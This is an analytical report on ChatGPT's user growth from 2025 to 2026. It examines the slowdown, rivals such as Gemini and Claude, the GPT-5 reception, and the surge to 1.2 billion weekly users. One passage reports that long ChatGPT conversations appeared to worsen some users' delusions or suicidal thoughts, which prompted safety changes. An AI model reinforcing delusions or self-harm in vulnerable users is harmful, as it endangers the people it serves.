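OpenAI announced no new user milestone between 6 October 2025, when growth still looked fast, and 27 February 2026. Estimates from Sensor Tower partly fill this gap. ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's monthly users grew by about 6% between August and November 2025, to roughly 810 million. *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (Varghese, 2026) reports one billion monthly app users in May 2026, up 62% in a year. Working backward from these two reports gives a rough series of monthly user numbers.

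| Month | Monthly users | Added per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | about 620 million (1 billion ÷ 1.62) | |
| August 2025 | about 760 million (810 million ÷ 1.06) | about 50 million |
| November 2025 | about 810 million | about 15 million |
| May 2026 | 1 billion | about 30 million |

Sensor Tower may have changed its method between the two reports, and its estimates probably leave out people who use ChatGPT only in a browser. Still, the drop in monthly growth from 50 million to 15 million is large. OpenAI's own count was growing by at least 48 million a month until early October, so the slowdown probably began around then. Web traffic also fits that date, since visits to the ChatGPT site peaked at more than six billion in October and then fell for two months, according to Similarweb figures in *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

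That was about two months after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3.

### Google's Gemini

Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini chatbot in autumn 2025 and 750 million in early February 2026, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). By July, Gemini had 950 million, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

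Nolan compared Gemini's 750 million users with Sensor Tower's figure of 810 million for ChatGPT and concluded that the gap was closing rapidly. Gemini was growing faster, but this comparison makes the gap look much too small. ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users, and its monthly total must have been higher. Google has not published a weekly figure for Gemini. 周 (2026), in *ChatGPT周活用户即将突破10亿，比预期节奏晚了半年*, expects it to be far below the monthly figure, because a court filing from a year earlier put Gemini's daily users at 10% of its monthly users.

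#### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) noted the reversal from three years earlier, when Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT.

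Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, was the obvious trigger. It came out in November and beat ChatGPT on several benchmark tests, and Google's image generator, Nano Banana, was attracting users, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Gemini gained 200 million users in three months, according to Edwards's *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (2025). Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, later called Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth.

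The memo is good evidence that Altman saw a threat, but it doesn't show that users were leaving for Gemini. He wrote it with a month left to reach a billion weekly users, so he had reason to press his staff whatever the cause of the slowdown. The improvements he wanted also suggest that ChatGPT itself had faults. They included faster and more reliable answers, more personalization and, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, the ability to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI held daily calls about the work and temporarily moved staff between teams.

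Gemini 3 also came too late to explain the whole shortfall. Google released it on 18 November, 43 days before the end of the year. If ChatGPT had been adding 48 million users a month and stopped growing that day, it would have fallen about 68 million users short by 31 December. The actual shortfall was probably between 100 million and 140 million.

Gemini had been growing quickly before that, but the timing also fits the theory poorly. Gemini added about 67 million monthly users a month in the three months to autumn 2025, when ChatGPT was still growing fast. Over the following quarter, Gemini's pace fell to about 33 million a month, and ChatGPT's fell by more than half. If Gemini had grown mainly by taking users from ChatGPT, ChatGPT should have slowed most while Gemini was growing fastest. The effect may have been delayed, though, since people may try a new chatbot for a few weeks before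 they give up the old one.

#### How ChatGPT's share fell while its users increased

The most widely quoted evidence for Gemini's effect comes from Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use. Blacker (2026) reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Kantrowitz, who first published the figures, says they cover only daily users of the mobile apps in the United States. Nolan describes them as shares of the app market without mentioning these limits.

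A company can gain users while its market share falls if the market grows fast enough. Blacker reports that the market grew by 152% over the same year. The table sets the whole market in January 2025 at 100 and applies the published shares. Its figures rely on the assumption that the 152% also refers to daily American users, which Blacker doesn't state.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
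|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1 | 114.2 | up 65% |
| Gemini | 14.7 | 63.5 | up 332% |
| Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) | 1.6 | 38.3 | about 24-fold |
| All others | 14.6 | 36.0 | up 147% |
| Whole market | 100 | 252 | up 152% |

ChatGPT's share of the American market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, but its audience grew by about two thirds because the market grew by 152% (45.3 ÷ 69.1 × 2.52 = 1.65). Even if the 152% figure covers a different market, ChatGPT still gained American users as long as the American market grew by more than about 53%.

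Grok's gain in the table is three quarters as large as Gemini's, so Grok also mattered as a rival in the United States. It was much smaller elsewhere.

ChatGPT's share can also fall without anyone leaving. Suppose ten people open ChatGPT every day and nobody uses another chatbot, so ChatGPT's share is 100%. If two of them start to use Gemini as well, the two apps' daily user counts add up to twelve, and ChatGPT's share drops to 83%. By the end of 2025, about 20% of chatbot users were using at least two apps, up from 5% two years earlier.

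#### Fewer daily users

ChatGPT's app lost daily users in the United States for four months in a row and worldwide for three, according to the March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which covers the period up to February. The American decline therefore began around November, the month Gemini 3 came out, and the worldwide decline around December. From August to February, Gemini's share of daily users rose from about 13% to 25% in the United States and from 9% to 25% worldwide. ChatGPT's loss of daily users is stronger evidence than the widely cited fall in its share from 69.1% to 45.3% over a year, because an app's share can fall even while its daily use grows.

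OpenAI's weekly user count still rose over those months. The daily count could have fallen at the same time if people opened ChatGPT on fewer days each week.

Apptopia's figures are more reliable for trends within one edition of a report than for comparisons between editions. The January edition of its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put ChatGPT's American share at about 35%, and the February edition put it at 45.3%. ChatGPT was losing daily users, so a ten-point jump is not believable, and the firm probably compared different sets of apps.

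Similarweb's estimates of website visits support the same conclusion for December. Gemini's visits rose by 28% that month and ChatGPT's fell by 5.6%, according to Nolan. Gemini's visits rose another 17% in January to about two billion, which implies that they grew by about 380 million in December, from 1.3 billion to 1.7 billion. If ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion visits in November, it lost about 330 million in December. The two amounts are close enough to suggest that some people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. School holidays probably also reduced ChatGPT's traffic, but they should have reduced Gemini's as well.

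Over the full year, though, ChatGPT added more visits than Gemini. Its monthly visits rose from 3.8 billion in January 2025 to 5.7 billion a year later, a gain of 1.9 billion. Gemini gained about 1.7 billion from a much smaller base.

Gemini's growth probably explains only part of the shortfall. Gemini added roughly 300 million monthly users between summer 2025 and early February 2026. If 46% of them used it in a given week, as with Meta's assistant in 2024, that is nearly 140 million weekly users. They could account for the whole shortfall only if almost all of them would otherwise have used ChatGPT and none of them used both, but many did use both.

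### Anthropic's Claude

Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had 56 million monthly app users in the second quarter of 2026, about one for every eighteen ChatGPT users. That was about 640% more than a year earlier, which means Claude had added about 48 million users to a base of fewer than eight million. Even if all of those new users had given up ChatGPT, they would account for less than half of a shortfall of 100 million.

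Most ChatGPT users who installed Claude did not give up ChatGPT. Varghese reports Sensor Tower data on Americans who used ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026. One month after installing Claude, they spent 5% less time on ChatGPT than their average over the previous eight months. The average ChatGPT user spent about 215 minutes a month on the app, according to Huang (2026) in *State of AI 2026*, so a 5% cut is about eleven minutes. Someone who cuts back by that much usually still counts as a weekly user.

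The same 5% average could result from a few people leaving ChatGPT entirely. If one in twenty Claude users had stopped using ChatGPT and the rest had used it as much as before, ChatGPT would have lost 2.8 million users worldwide, or about 0.3% of its weekly total.

Claude may not have caused even this small drop. The published result has no comparison group of similar people who didn't install Claude. Apptopia estimated that time spent in the ChatGPT app fell by 6.4% among all users between June and December 2025, before Claude's big rise. The two estimates cover different periods and come from different firms, but they suggest that Claude's new users may have behaved much like everyone else. People who were already losing interest in ChatGPT may also have been more likely to try a rival.

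Claude's growth also came too late. Claude had only about 1.5% of daily American chatbot app users in January 2026 and nearly 4% in February, according to Apptopia, so it could hardly have stopped ChatGPT from reaching a billion users in 2025. It may have slowed ChatGPT's American growth in spring 2026. Huang puts Claude's American share at nearly 14% in May, up from 4.4% a year earlier, counting people who use the app or the website.

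Claude did far more damage to OpenAI's business revenue. OpenAI missed revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and among large companies, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that summarised the Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, while OpenAI's was $24 billion in late March, according to SiliconANGLE. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at a quarter.

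These losses barely affect the weekly user count. A software company that switches its product from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's can cost OpenAI millions of dollars without reducing the number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's nine million paying business users in February were only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly total, so losing all of them to Anthropic would have explained less than half of the shortfall.

### Cancelled subscriptions

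Outlets summarising the Journal's story described OpenAI's churn differently. Reuters wrote of "subscriber defections", and Business Standard linked them to Gemini's growing popularity. Ynet News wrote of high churn among "existing users", which would be a much bigger problem, since most users have never paid.

Subscriber churn cannot fully explain the shortfall in users. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, so even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have accounted for at most half of the shortfall. Subscribers who cancel but keep using the free version still count as weekly users.

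The number of subscribers was rising anyway. *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026) calculates that subscribers grew from about 35 million in July 2025 to 50 million in February 2026, or by roughly 433,000 a week. That is a 43% increase, compared with about 29% for weekly users over nearly the same period.

Churn among *free* users is a more promising explanation, because a small change in it has a large effect on growth. Apptopia estimated the ChatGPT app's churn at 25% in February, the lowest of any chatbot it tracked. Suppose that is a monthly rate and applies to 800 million users. ChatGPT would lose 200 million users each month and would need 248 million new or returning ones to grow by 48 million. If churn rose to 28%, it would lose 224 million, and growth would halve to 24 million.

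A rise in churn of three percentage points could therefore have caused nearly the whole slowdown. Nobody has published figures that show whether churn rose that much. Apptopia's brief gives Claude's churn for August (55%) and February (36%), but ChatGPT's only for February.

### GPT-5 and a less engaging chatbot

A column in The Information traced the slowdown to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Users complained that the model was a smaller advance than they had expected and had a colder personality than GPT-4o. In early 2026, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered. They credited the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 updates, which had a warmer personality and did better at office work.

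By crediting the updates, the leaders implied that the original GPT-5 had been part of the problem. But they were talking to investors, who would find it more reassuring to hear about a flawed model that OpenAI had already replaced than about a rival that was still growing.

OpenAI's user figures don't show that GPT-5 slowed growth immediately. ChatGPT added at least 48 million weekly users a month between 4 August and 6 October, about the same as in the spring and early summer. The return to school, which had probably boosted growth a year earlier, may have hidden some losses. Some people may also have left gradually as they found the new model less pleasant to talk to.

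The Information's column put the start of the slowdown in the summer, but its July report put it in the fall, according to PYMNTS's summary. The fall date fits the user figures better.

Safety changes may also have slowed growth. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious after long conversations appeared to have worsened some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. According to the newspaper, Turley told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and managers set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

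According to that report, the head of ChatGPT was already worried about daily use in October, when growth appears to have weakened and before Gemini 3 was publicly released. The report doesn't separate the effect of the safety changes from that of everything else new in GPT-5, and a user who found the chatbot colder could have been reacting to either. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing users who received different versions at the same time, but it has published no such comparison.

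Apptopia's estimates of time spent offer some support for this. Time spent fell by 6.4% among all users between June and December 2025, and by a similar percentage among the most active tenth, from 148 to 139 minutes a day. Light use by newcomers could have lowered the overall figure, but it is a less likely explanation for the decline among the most active users. Either a less engaging product or a more attractive rival could have caused both declines.

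### The Pentagon agreement

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had declined a partnership with the department, which then blacklisted it. Some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest.

Huang reports that Sensor Tower estimated American uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about 200% above their average, or about three times the usual number. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* also cites a 200% rise from Sensor Tower, but that figure was published earlier in March and compares uninstalls with the previous month.

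Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store on 28 February. According to Sensor Tower, Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT each day from 1 to 5 March, after which ChatGPT led again, but by a smaller margin than before. According to Apptopia, however, ChatGPT was still ahead in American downloads on 1 March.

Neither firm published the usual number of uninstalls, so we don't know how many people "three times as many" represents. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT had 100 million American app users and 1% of them deleted the app in a normal week, tripling that rate would mean losing an extra two million users a week. If the peak had lasted all of March, the extra losses would come to about nine million, or 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. Some of those people would have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later.

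Nine million is enough to noticeably reduce one month's growth. But ChatGPT gained only about 100 million users between the end of February and the end of July, compared with the roughly 240 million it would have gained at its earlier pace. The backlash would explain only a small part of that shortfall. It can't explain the missed goal for 2025, because it started two months after the deadline.

Claude also gained users for reasons other than the protest. Huang writes that many people who deleted ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, but Apptopia attributed Claude's rise mostly to a better product and paid promotion, because the app had been climbing since late January. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER.

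### Fewer newcomers to reach

Growth may have slowed because most people who wanted a chatbot already had one. Blacker told Kantrowitz that the market was "flattening a bit" and that there might be a gap between early adopters and everyone else. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* argues that growth is far harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million.

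There is some evidence for this in rich countries, since Pew found little growth among American adults under 30 in the year to February 2026. But use was still rising quickly among Americans aged 30 to 49 and in Singapore, which already had the highest chatbot use in the OECD's comparison. Blacker also found that most people had never used a chatbot app.

A simple model shows that the slowdown is hard to explain this way. Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve for new products, in which the number of users added each month is *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*). Here *N* is the current number of users, *K* is the most the product can ever reach, and *r* sets the speed. Growth slows as *N* gets close to *K*.

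ChatGPT added 48 million users a month while growing from 700 to 800 million, and 21 million a month while growing from 800 to 900 million. Using the midpoints of those ranges, 750 and 850 million, in the formula gives two equations. Dividing one by the other removes *r* and gives a ceiling of about 913 million weekly users. ChatGPT had passed that by July 2026 and reached 1.2 billion in September. OpenAI rounds its figures, and the mildest slowdown consistent with them gives a ceiling of about 1.3 billion. That is possible, but it would leave ChatGPT almost no room to grow.

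OpenAI didn't believe it was near a ceiling. In early 2026 it told investors that it expected 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, The Information reported. Getting there from 910 million would require adding 30 to 40 million a month, well above the pace at the time. Companies tend to show investors optimistic forecasts, but saturation should also come on gradually, and ChatGPT's growth halved within a few months. Saturation probably slowed growth among young people in rich countries but didn't cause the sudden slowdown.

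### Limited computing power

A chatbot without enough computing power has to answer slowly or restrict free users, and either could put people off. OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that it needed more computing power, distribution and capital to meet demand. Altman's request for a faster and more reliable ChatGPT suggests that the service was sometimes slow or unreliable.

However, OpenAI had complained of the same shortage in December 2024 (Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), when ChatGPT was growing quickly, and ChatGPT still added 200 million weekly users over the next four months. The shortage is therefore a weak explanation for slower growth a year later, unless it had become much worse, and no public figures show that it had. OpenAI also had an interest in blaming the shortage in February, when it was announcing $110 billion of investment to pay for more computers.

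Limits on free use would probably reduce the number of messages more than the number of users, because someone who reaches a daily limit after ten messages already counts as active that week.

### Altman's claim of 10% monthly growth

On 6 February 2026, Altman told employees in a Slack message that ChatGPT was "back to exceeding 10% monthly growth". Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) relayed CNBC's report, and Business Today (2026) linked the claim to the "code red", which was meant to last eight weeks. Neither report specifies what was growing by 10%.

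If he meant weekly users, that growth did not last. At 10% a month, ChatGPT would have gone from 900 million on 27 February to a billion in the first days of April. It took until about the end of July, a rate of roughly 2% a month. The phrase "back to" is also odd, because weekly users had not grown by more than 10% a month since spring 2025, long before GPT-5.

A rebound after the holidays could make the claim of 10% monthly growth true for a single month. The Information's column put the count at 910 million weekly users early in the month it appeared. If that month was February, 10% growth implies about 827 million in early January. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in mid-December, so the count would have had to fall by several percent over Christmas and then recover. Web traffic did fall in December and rise in January. If so, most of January's growth would have come from existing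 users returning after the holidays.

Altman may equally have meant subscribers. Growing 10 percent to reach 50 million would mean adding about 4.5 million subscribers in a month, more than double the average monthly gain since July. That fits the record sign-ups OpenAI expected for January and February.

Outside estimates don't support 10% monthly growth in users. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 3.6% a month between November and May, and Apptopia's worldwide count of daily app users was still falling in February. Growth may well have picked up from its low point in late 2025, as OpenAI told investors, but by much less than Altman's message suggests.

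### Which explanations have the best evidence?

| Rank | Explanation | When it began | Large enough to explain 100 million missing users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competition from Gemini | Summer 2025, stronger from November | Possibly, if few people used both |
| 2 | GPT-5 and a less engaging chatbot | August 2025 | Possibly, but OpenAI has published no data |
| 3 | Fewer newcomers in rich countries | Gradual | Only in part |
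| 4 | Limited computing power | By December 2024 | Unknown |
| 5 | Claude | February 2026 | No |
| 6 | The Pentagon agreement | End of February 2026 | No |
| 7 | Cancelled subscriptions | Unclear | No |

Competition from Gemini ranks above dissatisfaction with GPT-5 as a cause because several firms independently measured Gemini's gains, while the evidence that GPT-5 hurt growth consists of complaints and what OpenAI's managers told staff and investors. This order could easily be wrong. Growth seems to have weakened before Gemini 3 came out, which suggests a problem with ChatGPT itself, but the loss of daily users began afterward, which points to Gemini. The two causes probably worked together, since people unhappy with GPT-5 had a better alternative by November than in August.

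## What did OpenAI announce in July 2026, and what has the count been since?

On 31 July 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote, "Our models now reach more than one billion active users." The sentence doesn't name ChatGPT or give the period over which the users were active. ChatGPT alone probably passed one billion weekly users in the first half of August. OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion by late September and gave the same number in early December.

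### A billion users of what?

Friar's essay on OpenAI's website is mostly about prices and infrastructure. The day before it was published, the company had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Friar argued that people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper. She gave the user count about halfway through, along with a figure of more than two million businesses, to show how much OpenAI can learn from the people who use its products.

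By contrast, when OpenAI reported more than 900 million users earlier in the year, it named both ChatGPT and the week.

AFP took the July figure to cover all of OpenAI's products. Its story ran the same day as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) and listed ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks in other applications. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) gave the same list on 3 August. Neither outlet named a source for this reading, and TechRepublic may have taken it from AFP.

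Friar's own text supports them. Just before the user count, she wrote that OpenAI learns from demand across ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. The count for "our models" could therefore even include people who use those companies' apps, but that is less likely because OpenAI would have trouble counting people who never deal with it directly.

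The total changes little depending on which products are counted. OpenAI's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users in mid-August, according to *OpenAI*, Sacra's profile of the company. That is 2% of a billion, and many of those users must also have used ChatGPT in the same week.

It matters much more that Friar didn't say whether she meant weekly or monthly users. Varghese reported that Sensor Tower had already estimated a billion monthly users for the ChatGPT app alone in May. If Friar meant monthly users, OpenAI had probably passed a billion months before she wrote, but if she meant weekly users, it had only just reached that number.

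### Did ChatGPT have a billion weekly users that day?

On the evening of 28 July, a little under three days before Friar's essay, The Information reported that ChatGPT was "on the precipice" of one billion weekly users.

ChatGPT had been adding at most 20 million weekly users a month since February, or about 660,000 a day. At that pace, it could have reached a billion by 31 July only if it was within about two million users of that total on 28 July. A gap of six million would have taken until 6 August to close, and 12 million until 15 August. With any of these gaps, a reporter could reasonably have described ChatGPT as on the precipice of a billion users.

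Later accounts suggest that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in August. The News in Data's October data story, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, found reports ranging from 6 August to a mid-August snapshot that OpenAI confirmed on 8 September. A snapshot gives only the latest possible date, since the count may have passed a billion some days earlier.

OpenAI's first clear statement on its own website came on 31 August, when it wrote in an announcement about advertising that ChatGPT had "more than 1 billion weekly active users", naming both the product and the period. On 8 September the company returned to broader wording in Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026): "Our products reach more than one billion weekly active users."

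Friar's phrase "our models" in July is weak evidence that ChatGPT alone was still short of a billion users. She wrote "our products" in September, when ChatGPT had already passed a billion by itself, so she seems to prefer broad wording when she writes about the whole company.

ChatGPT therefore passed one billion weekly users between 28 July and 31 August, most likely in the first half of August. Friar's sentence may still have been accurate for weekly users on the day if, for example, 994 million people had used ChatGPT that week and another seven million had used only Codex or ChatGPT Work. The difference of a week or two still leaves ChatGPT about seven months behind OpenAI's target.

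### From 1 billion to 1.2 billion

The next new figure came on 29 September, at OpenAI's annual developer conference in San Francisco. Altman said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Rocha's live report for the Portuguese newspaper Observador, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, also gives this figure for ChatGPT.

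| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Users | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Friar, essay on prices | more than 1 billion | "Our models", no period |
| 31 August | OpenAI, advertising announcement | more than 1 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |
| 8 September | Friar, essay on new models | more than 1 billion | "Our products", weekly |
| 29 September | Altman, developer conference | 1.2 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |
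| 2 November | Adam Fry, consumer product lead | 1.2 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |
| 2 December | OpenAI, press briefing | more than 1.2 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |

OpenAI also described the September figure more vaguely, as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", according to The News in Data. This could mean the users of all its products together, but the difference would be small. OpenAI said at the conference that its smaller products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the event. Even if the 1.2 billion included all 35 million and none of them used ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT would still have had about 1.165 billion.

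ChatGPT therefore gained about 200 million weekly users in the 60 days from 31 July to 29 September, or roughly 100 million a month. Its fastest pace over any of the longer periods before that was 52 million a month, in the winter of 2024–25. The percentage growth was less unusual, at nearly 10% a month, compared with 14% that winter and about 2% in spring 2026.

Rounding cannot explain the change. Even if ChatGPT had exactly a billion users on 31 July and Altman rounded 1.15 billion up to 1.2 billion, the gain would be 76 million a month, almost four times the highest spring pace consistent with the figures.

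A later start makes the growth look faster.

| Date on which ChatGPT had 1 billion | Days until 29 September | Users added per month |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 60 | 101 million |
| 6 August | 54 | 113 million |
| 15 August | 45 | 135 million |
| 3 September | 26 | 234 million |

After the conference, the published number stayed at 1.2 billion. Fry repeated that figure on 2 November. In early December, DoNews reported "more than" 1.2 billion and Faisal wrote "about" 1.2 billion.

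ChatGPT may still have been growing. If it had exactly 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September and just under 1.3 billion on 2 December, it added about 47 million a month, close to its pace in summer 2025. But it cannot have kept up the August and September pace of 100 million a month. At that rate, it would have passed 1.3 billion on 29 October, four days before Fry's interview, and 1.4 billion by the end of November. OpenAI would very likely have announced either number, since it was using the size of its audience to sell advertising.

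The average over the whole period is more reliable than the average for either half. ChatGPT added 200 to 300 million weekly users between 31 July and 2 December, or 49 to 74 million a month. That is at least as fast as in the summer of 2025, and more than twice as fast as in the spring of 2026.

### Why most of the growth probably came in September

Fry told the newsletter Big Technology at an OpenAI event in New York that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, IT之家 reported. Sacra reports the same increase, with 1.2 billion users on 2 November, "up from 1 billion two months earlier".

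Two months before 2 November is about 3 September. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users then and 1.2 billion on 29 September, it gained all 200 million in 26 days, or 7.7 million a day. It would have gained almost none in August or October.

Steady growth through August and September doesn't fit Fry's statement. At a steady rate, ChatGPT would have had about 1.11 billion users on 3 September, 34 days into the 60-day period. Its gain over the two months before his interview would have been about 90 million, less than half the gain he stated.

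| | Fry's two months end on 2 November | Fry's two months end on 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July to 3 September | almost no growth | about 113 million |
| 3 to 29 September | about 200 million | about 87 million |
| 29 September to 2 November | almost no growth | almost no growth |

The right-hand column assumes that Fry meant the time between two announcements. The July essay and the September conference were 60 days apart. An executive who remembered a billion at the end of July and 1.2 billion at the end of September could easily say "two months" in an interview five weeks later.

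Rounding makes the left-hand column less certain but doesn't change which month had the larger gain. Even if "1 billion" meant as much as 1.05 billion on 3 September, ChatGPT would have gained up to 50 million users in the 34 days before that date and at least 150 million in the 26 days after it.

Friar's essays give a separate hint of a September surge. Between 31 July and 8 September she raised the number of businesses from "more than two million" to 2.5 million, but left the number of users at "more than one billion". With steady growth, ChatGPT would have had about 1.13 billion users by 8 September, and she might have been expected to update the user figure along with the business one. If the count was still below 1.1 billion that day, ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in the next three weeks. But she may have repeated the figure because a billion is an attractive number, so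 the essays don't prove there was a surge.

ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the interview, describes ChatGPT's growth as "accelerated". By the time Fry spoke, growth was faster than in the spring but much slower than in September.

### What could have caused the jump?

At its spring pace, ChatGPT would have gained at most about 40 million weekly users in those 60 days, which leaves at least about 160 million of the 200 million to explain. The cause must have begun in August or September and mostly ended by October. OpenAI has not broken down the 200 million by country, age or date of sign-up, so possible causes have to be judged by their timing and size.

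#### New models

OpenAI released several models in these weeks. In her essay of 8 September, Friar promoted GPT-6 Astra as a "major step forward in AI capability". She also wrote that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which brought the company publicity just as the surge seems to have started. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were out by 22 September, when Willison wrote about them in a post he links to in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (Willison, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came too late to affect the new total, because OpenAI introduced it at the conference where Altman announced that figure.

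The dates fit a surge in September well, but there is no evidence that the models brought people in. A new model can raise the weekly count much only if people on the free plan notice the difference, and OpenAI has not said how many of the 200 million came for GPT-6. A new model doesn't always produce a jump, since the low-cost version of GPT-5.6 had been out since early July, when ChatGPT was still growing slowly.

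The launch of Sol and Luna could also have affected the measurement. If Altman's figure covered the seven days before the conference, 22 to 28 September, it came right after the two models' release, when curious occasional users may have made the week unusually busy. ChatGPT might have had a normal level of 1.12 billion and a launch-week peak of 1.2 billion. With ordinary growth of 40 million a month from the normal level, it would have been back at 1.2 billion by early December, and Fry's figure in between would have been 1.165 billion, rounded up. This is a guess, but it would explain both the jump and the flat autumn without extraordinary growth.

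#### The return to school

The timing also fits, because schools and universities in many countries reopen in August and September. That would also explain why growth faded in October, once students had returned. The summer holidays may have lowered the count in June and July, in which case part of the jump was returning students rather than new users.

The start of term probably has too small an effect to explain the whole gain. In the same weeks of 2025, the announced count rose from 700 to 800 million, or 14%, from all causes. The extra 160 million in 2026 is 16% on its own. Students have also become a smaller part of the audience since then, as older people have taken up ChatGPT. I expect the start of term to account for tens of millions of users, but not most of the gain.

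#### Wider availability

OpenAI did not announce that it was opening ChatGPT to large new countries in these months. Its cheap Go plan went on sale worldwide in January 2026, according to Sacra, at $8 a month in the United States. That was seven months before the jump, and a paid plan adds few weekly users anyway.

Advertising expanded at the right time. On 31 August OpenAI let businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy advertisements directly, and by 21 October its advertising platform covered 89 countries, up from just over 40, Radar Digital reported. But people in those countries could already use ChatGPT. Advertising income could have paid for more generous free limits, though OpenAI said in its August announcement only that it helps keep the free version available.

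Cheaper computing may have removed an obstacle to growth. Friar wrote in July that OpenAI had cut the cost of running its models by 20%, which means the same money pays for 25% more use. That would be enough to serve 1.2 billion people instead of a billion at the same level of use per person, but it doesn't explain why another 200 million people wanted to use ChatGPT.

India probably gained about 100 million users between January and November. It is the only country with a company figure that covers these months. Even if all of those users had joined in August and September, half of the jump would have come from other countries.

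#### More frequent use

Existing users may also have started using ChatGPT every week instead of once or twice a month. If weekly users were still 57% of monthly users, as in summer 2024, a billion weekly users would have meant about 1.75 billion monthly users. ChatGPT could then have reached 1.2 billion weekly users without any new users if the weekly share had risen to 69%.

Fry said that users made 1.5 billion images a week, about twice as many as in the first days of the spring 2025 image craze, that about 250 million people a week, or one in five, dictated to ChatGPT or talked with it, and that questions people would otherwise type into a search engine had reached about 20% of Google's volume. All three uses give people reasons to come back each week. But ClawBeat and Sacra report only the November figures, and without those from July it is unclear whether these uses grew along with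 the user count or had been common for some time.

#### A changed definition

The published figures jump suddenly and then stay flat, as they would if OpenAI had changed how it counts users. OpenAI has not announced such a change, and outsiders cannot check for one without a published definition of a user.

Adding Codex and ChatGPT Work to the total could account for at most about 35 million of the 200 million. Their weekly users rose from 20 million in mid-August to more than 35 million in late September, and they would add far fewer to the total if most of them also chat with ChatGPT.

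Adding people who use ChatGPT without logging in would have a larger effect. However, OpenAI had probably been counting them for at least a year, because Turley's August 2025 figure nearly matches the total that Radar Digital cites from the company's study, which included logged-out users. The match would not be evidence of this if logged-in users alone were also close to 700 million.

New models and the return to school have the best-documented timing, and together they could plausibly explain much of the jump. The only evidence for a changed definition is the shape of the curve. The size of each effect is unknown, and the only evidence for the jump is OpenAI's own figures.

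## Did ChatGPT reach a billion faster than other products?

ChatGPT reached a billion users sooner after its launch than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, whichever of the usual start dates is used. Meta's AI assistant was faster, taking only 20 months according to Meta.

### Sensor Tower's estimate

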